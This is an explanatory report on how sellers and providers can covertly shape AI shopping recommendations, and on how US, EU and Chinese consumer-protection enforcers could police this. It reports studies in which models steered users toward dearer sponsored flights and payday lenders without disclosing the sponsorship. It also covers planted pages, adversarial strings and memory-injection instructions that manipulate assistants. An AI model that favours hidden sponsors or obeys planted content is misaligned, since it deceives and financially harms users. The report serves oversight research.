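# Consumer protection agencies and public exposure campaigns as instruments of AI oversight

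## What is covert commercial influence on an AI recommendation, and who could police it?

Covert commercial influence on an AI recommendation occurs when a seller's payment or effort changes what an AI assistant recommends and nobody tells the user. An AI assistant is a chatbot or AI search tool that answers questions in its own words, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Sellers have long paid for similar influence through fake reviews and native advertising, which is advertising made to look like the editorial or independent content around it. Consumer protection agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already police both. It is an open question whether their tools still work when the advertisement takes the form of a chatbot's advice.

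Survey estimates of how many people take such advice vary widely. L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* (2026) found that about 30% of US consumers had recently used AI to research, compare or choose a purchase, based on a sample of 19,122 in April 2026. The National Retail Federation, a trade body, found that 49% of consumers planned to use AI for their 2026 holiday purchases (reported in Bennett, 2026, *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots*). Bank of America found that 72% had no such plans, up from 49% a year earlier (reported in Sataua, 2026, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*). The retailers' figure looks high, because *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that only about half of US adults used chatbots at all in February 2026. Some respondents were probably counting the AI summaries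 in search results, which six in ten adults read. The L.E.K. figure at least measures what people did rather than what they intended, though L.E.K. is a consultancy that advises retailers.

In a September 2025 survey by the British consumer organisation Which?, between 70% and 72% of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot users said they trusted the tool a fair amount or a lot. In the L.E.K. Consulting survey, 94% of AI users checked the output before buying, most often through search engines (48%) and reviews (47%). Such checks offer limited protection, because shoppers may find the same reviews that a seller planted for the assistant.

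### How an assistant arrives at a product

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the best mattress. The developer trained the underlying language model on an enormous body of text, including shop pages, forum threads and product reviews. If that text often praised one brand, the model is likely to name that brand even without access to the web. Tracing the recommendation back to particular pages is hard.

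Training data goes stale, so many assistants also search the web. Software turns the user's question into search queries, fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the model writes its reply from that material. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it means an article published last week can shape an answer today. ChatGPT's shopping research feature works this way. According to OpenAI, it reads retailers' product pages directly, cites its sources and avoids spammy sites.

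The provider, the company that runs the assistant, adds its own instructions. It can put them in a system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation and users normally do not see. It can also train the model further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. Most of this is routine, such as setting rules on dangerous products. Separate advertising software may also match an advertiser's message to the topic of the conversation and place it near the answer.

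OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes how several of these parts meet in one product. ChatGPT selects items using:

- the user's question and stored preferences
- price and description data from suppliers, along with other outside content
- the response the model generated before it had any search results
- OpenAI's own safety and product policies.

ChatGPT then ranks the shops that sell the item by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the shop makes it. OpenAI does not verify the reviews that ChatGPT summarises. The model also generates labels such as "Budget-friendly", which may mean only that reviewers often mentioned good value.

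OpenAI's help page states that product results are not ads. Another copy of the page adds that they are not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". A company that favoured a business partner in its results would plainly break the second promise but arguably not the first.

### Four routes to the same mattress

The assistant recommends one brand of mattress, with a sentence or two in its favour. The brand may simply be good, but there are also four commercial explanations, and the user would read the same reply under each.

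| Route | Why the answer names this brand | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Paid placement | The maker paid the provider to show or mention it | The maker and the provider |
| (b) Hidden steering | The provider tuned or instructed the model to favour its partners | The provider, perhaps the partners |
| (c) Planted content | The maker paid a firm to plant articles and reviews for assistants to find | The maker and the firm, often not the provider |
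| (d) Agent commission | The provider of a shopping agent earns a fee when the agent buys this brand | The provider and the seller |

Paid placement is covert when it has no label or when the paid mention appears in the sentences of the answer itself. It is then native advertising, but the user has no separate article to compare it with. Paid placement can also be disclosed. Google explains that a "Sponsored" label on Google Shopping means that an advertiser's payment may also affect how offers rank, and that Google earns money from clicks on them. According to Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, ChatGPT's ads are labeled and sit below the answer.

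Hidden steering does not require an advertisement. A system prompt instruction to prefer partner brands might be enough, as might training that rewards answers naming them. The FTC's proposed policy statement, open for comment until 31 July 2026, treats distorting AI outputs for undisclosed ideological ends as possible deception. The agency's announcement does not mention commercial ends, but its reasoning seems to apply to them too, because it rests on users' reasonable expectations of objectivity and accuracy.

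Planted content comes from outside the provider. The mattress maker, or a firm it hires, publishes rankings, articles or reviews for assistants to find and repeat. This is part of generative engine optimization (GEO), the trade of shaping online material so that AI assistants mention a client. Much of GEO is honest, such as correcting product descriptions and sending OpenAI an accurate product feed, and L.E.K. Consulting recommends this sort of work to brands. But some firms invent experts and publish fabricated reviews in bulk, as China's state broadcaster CCTV showed in March 2026. In such cases the provider may know as little about the deception as the user does, which complicates legal action against it.

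Agent commission arises with shopping agents, AI software that can complete a purchase as well as recommend one. Sataua mentions ChatGPT Wallet, which lets eligible users pay for purchases through an agent, and Meta's Muse, which prepares purchases for the user's approval. So far, only 8% of the AI users in the L.E.K. Consulting survey had completed a purchase entirely through an agent. A commission can create a conflict of interest even if nobody tells the agent to favour anyone. A provider has no reason to prefer one mattress seller over another if they all pay the same rate. But if rates differ, or some sellers pay nothing, a provider that tunes its agent to raise revenue could end up with one that favours the better payers. Snyder, who works for an advertising industry body, says affiliate and commerce arrangements are harder to see than an ordinary ad.

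### Who the enforcers are

In the United States, the FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The agency's memo on its powers (FTC, 2025) sets out a test for each. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

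The agency has strong investigative powers. It can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to hand over documents, give testimony or answer questions in writing. Under Section 6(b) of the Act, it can also order companies to answer questions for a general study not tied to an enforcement case, and publish some of its findings. For routes (b) and (d), these powers may matter more than any other, because the proof is in system prompts, training records and contracts that no outsider can see.

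Its power to punish is weaker. For a first breach of Section 5 alone, the FTC can obtain an order or an injunction to stop the conduct, and in some cases redress for consumers, but no civil penalty. Penalties become available in three situations:

- the company has violated a final FTC order against it
- the company has broken a specific FTC rule and knew, or should have known, that the rule forbade the conduct
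- the company knowingly did what the FTC had already condemned in a litigated case against somebody else.

Even then the FTC has to ask a federal court to impose them.

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce broadly similar state laws against deceptive practices. They can investigate, settle and sue, and the National Association of Attorneys General lists injunctions, civil penalties, restitution and licence suspensions among the possible remedies. Their powers differ from state to state. A state may still bring a case against a provider in a year when the provider faces no risk of federal action.

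Enforcement in the EU is mainly national. According to the European Commission's *Consumer protection cooperation regulation*, each country's authority can get information from banks and domain registrars to identify a trader, send in mystery shoppers, and order the immediate removal of websites that host scams. An official could use mystery shopping to test a chatbot by asking it to recommend a mattress, as an ordinary consumer would. When trader and consumer are in different countries, the authorities work together through the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network. They can also run sweeps, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines as coordinated investigations of a consumer market. In coordinated cases, they can fine a company or accept its commitment to change its conduct. The maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

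The European Commission coordinates this work and can alert the network to a problem, but it cannot enforce the rules directly (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). On 11 November 2026, it proposed gaining its own powers to investigate very large cases and fine traders up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree to the proposal.

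China divides the job between two regulators. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces the laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights, largely through local bureaus. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, seize goods, confiscate illegal income and impose fines without first going to court. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) supervises online content and generative AI services. It can summon a company's managers, order corrections and have a service suspended. In the mattress example, SAMR would naturally oversee the maker and the GEO firm, and the CAC would oversee the assistant's provider.

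Consumer organisations and broadcasters can expose companies, but only an authority or a court can punish them. The consumer organisation Which? can test chatbots and publish the results. The broadcaster CCTV names companies every 15 March in its consumer rights programme, the 315 Gala. Some organisations in Europe can send formal alerts to the enforcement network, and some can sue on consumers' behalf.

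### The tools they would use

False-advertising law covers untrue or misleading claims. If the answer cites an independent test that ranked the mattress first, and no such test took place, the dispute is over whether the maker, the GEO firm or the provider is responsible. An agency has a much weaker case if the mattress is decent and the answer is merely favorable.

A disclosure duty concerns the payment and applies however good the mattress is. US law requires disclosure of a material connection, meaning a link between endorser and seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. For the duty to work, somebody must know about the payment and be able to tell the user. The provider meets both conditions under routes (a), (b) and (d), but often does not under route (c). Under that route, even if a reviewer writes "the maker paid me" at the top of an article, the assistant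 may leave those words out of its summary. In the United States, this tool also overlaps with the previous one, because an omission can itself be deceptive under Section 5.

Public exposure means publishing an offender's name or conduct so that the damage to its reputation serves as a partial penalty. An agency, a broadcaster or a consumer organisation can do this even when no law has been broken. Its effect depends on the target having a reputation worth protecting, as a national mattress brand, OpenAI and Google do. A small GEO firm that can close and reopen within days under another name has very little to lose.

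## How easily can an AI recommendation be bought or planted?

Researchers have closely studied two of the four routes, planted content and hidden steering. In both cases, they used little more than text to change what recent models recommend. There is less evidence on paid placement and agent commissions, and none of the studies below found a major provider secretly steering its assistant towards sellers that pay the provider.

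### Rewriting a page so that an assistant prefers it

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term generative engine optimization in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 queries and the top five Google results for each. For each query, they rewrote one of the five pages, gave all five to GPT-3.5 and measured how much of its answer cited the rewritten page, with early sentences counting for more. The best rewrites added quotations, statistics or references, and raised this measure by up to 40%. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, the gain was up to 37%. These figures describe how prominent a source became and don't show whether that prominence leads to sales. Only a tenth of the queries concerned a transaction such as a purchase.

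*Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested this with ten invented coffee machines. The researchers asked Llama-2, an open model, for an affordable one, and it almost never suggested the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199. They then used an algorithm to search for a string of characters that, when added to the machine's product page, would move it to the top of the answer. The string it found was gibberish to a human reader, but it made the ColdBrew Master the top recommendation in most of 200 runs. When the researchers shuffled the order of the products, the string helped in only about 40% of runs, until they optimized it for shuffled lists. The algorithm needs access to the model's internals, which a seller has with an open model but not with ChatGPT.

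Later studies have found the simple methods less effective. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found that most rewriting techniques were largely ineffective. Moving a page higher in the list of sources the model reads worked significantly better, and the gains shrank as more sellers adopted the methods.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found similar pressure on sellers in three commercial models. When products looked identical, the models recommended only well-known brands. This dominance disappeared once the products differed in quality, and product characteristics explained 82% of the variation in rank. Wording that invoked an authority's endorsement could also end the dominance, with an effect equal to a real improvement of 0.17 rating points. But when every brand used such wording, the benefit to each fell from 0.802 to 0.007 on the study's scale, and brands that abstained got no recommendations at all.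 An honest seller therefore has a strong reason to use it too. According to the China Media Project, the founder of one Chinese GEO firm told CCTV that his clients similarly hope their rivals will abstain while they carry on themselves.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to current products in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* They put pages for 80 invented brands on a live website. Each brand had six versions of one product with identical specifications, one plain and five rewritten with different GEO methods. ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok then opened the pages and ranked the versions. By chance, each version would come first for about 17% of brands. The version rewritten with a method called CORE came first for 76% on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. CORE repeatedly shows a text to a model and revises the text based on its rank. In its final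 rounds, it used rankings from ChatGPT itself.

This 76% rate may not carry over to real recommendations. The researchers gave the assistants the page addresses, so the pages never had to compete to be found, and *C-SEO Bench* suggests that being found matters more than wording. The versions differed only in their text and by at most 0.2% in price, in either direction, so the assistants had little besides the wording to choose by. The order of the links also mattered. With equal prices, CORE's share of first places on Gemini was 83% when the links were shuffled, but only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same texts directly instead of visiting the site, ranked CORE's version last on average and most often preferred the plain one.

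An automated check found unsupported numbers in only one of CORE's 80 product descriptions, so an agency looking for false figures would find little to object to. But all five methods also rewrote the customer reviews, and a real seller who did that would be faking reviews.

The studies measure different things, so they don't clearly show whether the effect has shrunk or grown since 2023. Adding statistics to a page was among the best methods in 2023. In the 2026 test, against stronger competition, it came first for only 5% to 11% of brands, though on average it still beat leaving the page unchanged. Simple methods seem to have become less effective, but methods that learn from an assistant's own rankings can strongly influence current models, at least once the assistant is reading the page.

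### The hot-dog test

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his personal website about which tech journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. According to the account quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating his claims less than 24 hours later, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke. Germain then added the words "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests that the claims came from live web search rather than training data.

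Germain had picked a topic that was easy to dominate because its Google search trend is a flat line, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out.

Suppose an assistant reads five pages before it answers. If the web has only one page on the subject, that page supplies all the evidence. But for a question like "What is the best mattress?", a planted page has to displace an established page from the top five, and the other four may still contradict it. To control the answer, a mattress maker would probably have to plant several pages and get most of them into the results.

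Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to copy Germain's trick by publishing a page naming her the hot dog eating champion, but the chatbot still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that his claim had more support by then, from his original page, several blog posts and his BBC article. The BBC article apparently helped even though it said the claim was false.

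An AI recommendation can appear to have the support of several sources even when they are all interested parties, such as sellers praising their own products. Germain also cites a study, which he does not name, of ChatGPT's answers to requests for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first.

Some firms sell this kind of false agreement. The China Media Project reports that GEO services are sold openly on the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, at 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) for three months. One provider guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. That is only a sales promise, but software of this kind did get chatbots to recommend the Apollo-9, a wristband that does not exist. Caixin Global cites a cybersecurity professor, Li Chaozhuo, who explains that a model cannot reliably tell whether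 agreement between websites reflects a real consensus.

Answers to narrow questions are therefore probably the easiest to manipulate. A mattress maker that cannot influence the answer to "best mattress" might still influence the answer to "best mattress for a narrowboat", where a few planted pages could make up most of the available material. Germain warns against relying on assistants for product recommendations, breaking news and local businesses.

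### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to insert themselves into those notes. Their web pages had a button that offered an AI summary but also carried an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, one click could bias the assistant's answers in the company's favor for months, long after the user has forgotten the page.

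Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and free tools made the technique easy to copy. The effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft did not report how many users ended up with a changed memory or a worse recommendation.

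Planted memories are harder for an enforcer to detect than planted articles, which anybody can look up. A planted memory affects only one person's assistant, so an official who asks the same question from a new account would see nothing wrong.

### Telling the model to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models respond to hidden steering. They set up a travel assistant whose system prompt named sponsoring airlines and suggested, but did not require, that the model give them priority. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed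 well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor.

In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that had no sponsorship deal. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. When they did, they failed to make the sponsorship clear in 65% of cases on average. The study calls this concealment, but it measured only whether the disclosure was there, so the omission may not have been deliberate. The models left out the price much less often (21%). The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, so a false-advertising case against such a reply would have to rest on what it left out.

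A third test used a harmful product, payday loans. The system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, and the user described serious money problems.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Did not make the sponsorship clear | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
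| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | at least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of these four models to push the expensive flight, but when it did bring up a sponsored option, it almost never mentioned the sponsor. Grok pushed the expensive flight more often but was also more likely to mention the sponsor. A regulator therefore could not assume that a model that rarely pushes sponsored options would disclose the sponsor when it does.

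Wu and colleagues also varied the commission (1%, 10% or 20%) and the user's wealth. They fitted a logistic model in which the odds of a sponsored recommendation depended on a baseline tendency, the price gap as a share of the user's wealth, and the size of the commission. Most of the AI models responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. One reason may be that many already favoured the sponsor so often that a higher commission could barely increase the rate. For agent commissions, this suggests that a provider instructing a model to favour particular sellers is a greater danger than the model working out which seller pays most.

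*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The open-weight models picked the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. When the models mentioned a sponsored alternative to the flight the user wanted, about 70% of replies did not make the sponsorship clear. The two OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender in all 200 trials.

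The replication also shows how imprecise such figures can be. Maier and colleagues first measured a concealment rate of 3%, because the model that graded the replies could also read the private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared. Small choices like this moved results by tens of percentage points. The broad finding held up in the replication, but an enforcement case should not rely heavily on any single percentage.

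Steering and planting can also be combined. In an experiment described in *The Illusion of Choice*, researchers corrupted the sources and also instructed the model to reframe them. In an artificial task with known right answers, people's decisions became less accurate by up to 50 percentage points, and AI agents' decisions by up to 28. Providers may also be able to mix advertising into answers without losing much general quality. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to serve ads lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

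All of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Wu and colleagues used simulated users and steered the models only through prompts, whereas a provider could train the preference into a model. Neither sponsorship study tested GPT-6 or Gemini 3.6. The experiments show that a provider could get many models to steer users, and that the users would often not be told.

### What researchers have found in deployed products

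Maier and colleagues note that Google brought ads to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began its ChatGPT ad pilot in January 2026, which reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) cite the only audit of deployed chatbot ads that they know of, which confirmed that ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer. The audit is reassuring about visible ads, but it cannot rule out a hidden instruction in a system prompt.

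When an AI agent searches for products or compares prices, it often calls an outside tool through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The tool's operator can slip paid items into the results, or affiliate links that earn the operator a fee. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible tool servers and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. On 226 servers, ads appeared in the actual results.

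This kind of advertising is rare but poorly disclosed. Only 9% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the item. About 65% of the links hid where they led. Even when an ad has a proper label, the model may leave it out, just as it may leave out a paid reviewer's disclosure.

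The true share may be higher, since the researchers could not inspect 159,724 servers that require a login. They also did not verify payments or trace the ads to users' purchases. The money goes to the operator of a tool, which may have no connection with the company that runs the shopping agent. That company could pass on a paid recommendation without earning anything from it, much as it does with planted content.

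### What the providers do about it

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. The presenter of Scientific American's podcast then searched for another of Germain's inventions, a ranking of traffic police by hula-hooping skill, and Google's AI Overview presented the fictional officers as real.

Microsoft says Copilot filters known kinds of malicious instruction, separates the user's instructions from outside text, and lets users inspect and delete what the assistant remembers. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. This is some evidence of progress, but Microsoft gives no success rate. Caixin Global reports that Tencent's Yuanbao assistant filters content in several layers and that Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature, but it gives no figures for either.

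Kong and colleagues measured one defence, which was to move every product description with unsupported numbers below the others. Pages with added statistics then never came first, because they all contained such numbers. But CORE's share of first places on ChatGPT rose from 83% to 86%, because the check had removed some of its competition. A filter for false claims may therefore help sellers who manipulate recommendations by other means.

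Claude ignored the hot-dog page and marked down CORE's texts, which suggests that models can resist some planted content. Nobody has shown which part of Claude's design or training is responsible.

A provider could counter hidden steering by instructing its model to put the user first. This worked for many of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to serve only the customer. Users can also reduce steering by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. In tests by Maier and colleagues, this cut sponsored picks from 47% to 1% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. However, users have to know to ask, and a table built from planted reviews would be no more reliable than the reviews themselves.

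## How does US law treat hidden endorsements, disguised advertising and fake reviews?

Technical defences stop only some of this influence, so it matters whether the law can deter it. Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main federal law against deceptive practices, does not mention endorsements or reviews. The FTC has filled in the details through policy statements, guides and individual cases. Since October 2024, a rule on fake reviews has also allowed it to seek a fine for a first offence. Before that, a seller caught buying praise for the first time usually risked little more than an order to stop.

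### What makes a practice deceptive

The FTC set out the modern test in a policy statement of 1983. Fair (2019) notes that a federal appeals court later cited the statement with approval in a case against the food company Kraft. The test has three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
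3. The representation, omission or practice is material.

Suppose a mattress maker pays a blogger $2,000 to put its product at the top of a list of the ten best mattresses. Even if everything the blogger writes about the mattress is true, the list implies that the blogger chose the winner on merit, and it omits the payment. Either the implied claim or the omission could satisfy the first element. The FTC's statement also gives more familiar examples, such as misleading prices and bait-and-switch selling, in which a shop advertises a cheap item in order to sell a more expensive one. Because the practice only has to be "likely" to mislead, the agency does not have to find a reader who was actually fooled.

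The FTC then asks how a reasonable reader would understand the list as a whole. Small print at the bottom may not be enough to correct a misleading impression. If the seller is addressing a particular group, such as children or people with an illness, the agency asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. If the list has several reasonable readings, the seller is responsible for any that are misleading, even if many readers are not misled. In the Kraft case, the court also let the FTC rely on its own reading of an advertisement, without a consumer survey, where the implied claim was reasonably clear.

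The FTC (2016) restated that a claim or omission is material if it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product. Claims about price, safety and effectiveness nearly always qualify. A hidden payment usually does too, because people give a paid ranking less weight than an independent one. The agency need not prove that anybody was injured, as Fair points out, or that the seller meant to mislead. It can therefore act even if the mattress is excellent value and the blogger sincerely loves it.

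The test is broad, but it must be argued separately for each advertisement, and a company can always dispute how reasonable readers would have understood the ad. The FTC has therefore published guidance for recurring situations.

### When an endorser has to disclose a payment

The FTC's EndorsementGuides explain how Section 5 applies to people who recommend products. The agency last updated them in July 2023, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. They define an endorsement as an advertising message that consumers are likely to take for the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser can be a celebrity, a customer, an expert or an organisation.

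An endorser's material connection to the seller must be disclosed clearly if the audience would not expect it. Payment is a material connection, and free products, a job with the company, a family tie or the chance of a prize can also count. A television commercial with a film star needs no disclosure of payment because viewers assume that the advertiser paid the star. Readers of a mattress blog usually don't assume that the seller paid the blogger, so such a payment usually has to be disclosed.

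A disclosure has to be hard to miss and easy to understand. On social media and other interactive services it should be unavoidable, so a notice that appears only after the reader clicks "more" is unlikely to be enough. Revision Legal, another law firm, explains that under the Guides an advertiser also may not take an endorsement out of context, or boost, edit or suppress reviews in a way that distorts what consumers think.

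Both the advertiser and the endorser can be liable when the endorser fails to disclose a payment. The 2023 version adds intermediaries such as advertising agencies, public relations firms and review brokers. A GEO firm that pays bloggers on a mattress maker's behalf would probably count as an intermediary.

But the Guides are not binding law. A company cannot be fined for breaching them, and the FTC still has to prove all three elements of deception.

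### Advertising that looks like something else

In December 2015 the FTC issued a policy on native advertising, the *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*. Under this policy, an advertisement's format can mislead people even if every word in it is accurate. The FTC considers whether reasonable readers would think the material was independent, impartial or from somebody other than the advertiser. To decide this, it compares the advertisement's style and appearance with the content around it.

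If readers can't easily tell an advertisement from the content around it, the advertisement needs a label they will notice before they click. A disclosure on the page that opens comes too late, because the reader has already been misled into clicking. The FTC calls this a deceptive door opener, and it had earlier brought cases against door-to-door salesmen who hid the purpose of their visit. Some advertisements are so obviously commercial that they need no label.

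FTC staff had already applied much the same reasoning to search engines, which are the closest older relative of AI assistants. In 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained that several search engines were mixing paid results with unpaid ones. Staff decided against formal action, but in June 2002 they wrote to search companies with three recommendations:

- to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones with clear and conspicuous disclosures
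- to explain any use of paid inclusion, in which a site pays to be in the index without a guaranteed rank
- to avoid statements that might mislead people about how the results were produced.

Most users probably did not know about the payments. In a survey for the magazine publisher Consumers Union that year, 60% of internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list certain sites more prominently.

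In June 2013 staff wrote again to 24 companies, including Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and 17 specialised search sites for shopping, travel and local businesses. Staff observed that the labels and shading had become less noticeable since 2002. They recommended clearer shading or borders, and plain labels close to the results. They also wrote that if a person asks a device for an Italian restaurant by voice and hears a paid result, the disclosure should be audible. They said the same principle would apply whatever form search took later.

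Neither set of letters accused a company of breaking the law, and neither came with a penalty. They are good evidence of what the FTC considers deceptive, but weak evidence that it can make companies comply. The labels became less noticeable over eleven years, which suggests that the first set had no lasting effect on its own.

### Three cases about bought recommendations

In March 2015, the department store Lord & Taylor promoted a new clothing line to young women by giving 50 fashion influencers a paisley dress. It paid each of them between $1,000 and $4,000 to post an Instagram photo of themselves wearing it. The contracts required them to tag the store and use a hashtag, but did not require them to mention the payment. Lord & Taylor approved the posts in advance. The posts reached 11.4 million people, and the dress sold out.

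The store had also paid the online magazine *Nylon* for an article about the line and reviewed the article before publication. The article carried no disclosure of the payment. In March 2016, the FTC charged Lord & Taylor with passing off both the article and the Instagram posts as independent, and with failing to disclose that it had paid the influencers. Lord & Taylor paid no money in the settlement, but agreed not to misrepresent paid material as independent and to monitor its endorsers.

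The second case involved LendEDU, which ran a website that compared student loans, personal loans and credit cards. It told visitors that its information was objective and that payments from lenders did not affect it. According to the FTC's complaint of February 2020, LendEDU gave better ranks and ratings to companies that paid for them. It also had favourable reviews on the review site Trustpilot, but staff or their friends, family and associates had written or made up 111 of the 126 reviews there. LendEDU and its three managers paid $350,000 and agreed to stop misrepresenting the rankings.

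LendEDU's case closely resembles that of a company secretly selling its recommendations. Consumers came to LendEDU for advice, and it took money from the firms it recommended while claiming to be neutral. The FTC did not have to show that the top-ranked loan was bad, because LendEDU had broken an explicit promise about its method. If a site made no such promise, the agency would have to argue that the layout or the word "best" implied neutrality. The search engine letters suggest that staff would be willing to make that argument.

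The third case is closer to planted content. In 2017 the FTC settled with Son Le and Bao Le, two brothers who sold trampolines online. They had set up supposedly independent review bodies, including Trampoline Safety of America, which recommended the brothers' own brands. They agreed to stop and, like Lord & Taylor, paid nothing. An AI assistant searching the web for the safest trampoline could easily have mistaken such a site for an independent source.

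### Why the money is hard to recover

Companies sometimes paid nothing even when the deception was deliberate. Managers at the cosmetics brand Sunday Riley told staff to write reviews on the retailer Sephora's website and hide their identities. The FTC's 2019 settlement required no payment. Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that a company caught under such terms would be no worse off than an honest one, and that the order would deter nobody.

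A year after LendEDU, the Supreme Court made it even harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers. *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) concerned Scott Tucker, a payday lender whose companies had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans. A lower court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the FTC had relied on for decades to obtain refunds. The agency told Congress that spring that refunds over the previous five years had totaled $11.2 billion.

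All nine justices ruled against the FTC. Section 13(b) allows a court to issue a permanent injunction and does not mention money. The Court reasoned that an injunction stops future conduct, while a refund makes up for past conduct. Congress had provided for refunds in Section 19 and had attached conditions. Those conditions would be pointless if the FTC could get the same money under Section 13(b) without meeting them.

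Section 19 gives the FTC two ways to obtain redress. If a company has broken one of the agency's rules on unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC can go straight to court. Otherwise it must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings, which can take years, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. For a secretly paid ranking, the outcome of this second route is uncertain.

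Fines are separate from redress, and Section 5 alone doesn't allow them for a first breach. In October 2021 the FTC tried to make fines easier to seek by sending more than 700 companies a notice of its older decisions against fake reviews and misleading endorsements. A company that received the notice can no longer easily plead ignorance, but the agency would still have to show that the new conduct matches what it condemned in those decisions.

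The FTC can still obtain money through settlements. In a settlement reached in 2022, after *AMG*, the fashion retailer Fashion Nova paid $4.2 million over charges that it had blocked negative reviews, according to the FTC. A company may pay to avoid a long dispute or bad publicity, but it has less reason to do so if it knows the agency might win no money in court.

### The Consumer Review Rule

A rule solves both problems, because the FTC can seek redress and penalties from anyone who breaks it. The agency had proposed one on reviews after *AMG*, and published the final text in August 2024 as the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). It took effect on 21 October 2024 and is usually called the Consumer Review Rule. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), from a public relations trade site, counts six bans. The first of them, on fake reviews,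 treats creating a review differently from buying one:

| Banned practice | Example | Knowledge required by the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, creating or selling a fake review | A GEO firm invents customers who love a mattress | None stated |
| Buying a fake review | The mattress maker pays for those reviews | The maker knew or should have known they were fake |
| Paying for a review that has to be positive or negative | A refund in return for five stars | None stated |
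| Undisclosed reviews by insiders | A manager praises the mattress as if he were a customer | None stated for the manager's own review; for some other insider reviews, the business knew or should have known of the connection |
| Passing off a site the business controls as independent | The maker runs a "sleep institute" that ranks mattresses | None stated |
| Suppressing negative reviews | The maker hides one-star reviews but implies that it shows them all | None stated for this example |
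| Buying or selling fake followers or views | The maker buys 50,000 followers run by bots | The buyer or seller knew or should have known they were fake |

The ban on fake reviews covers AI-generated ones. The FTC also proposed banning review hijacking, in which a seller moves one product's reviews to another product's page, but left that provision out of the final Rule.

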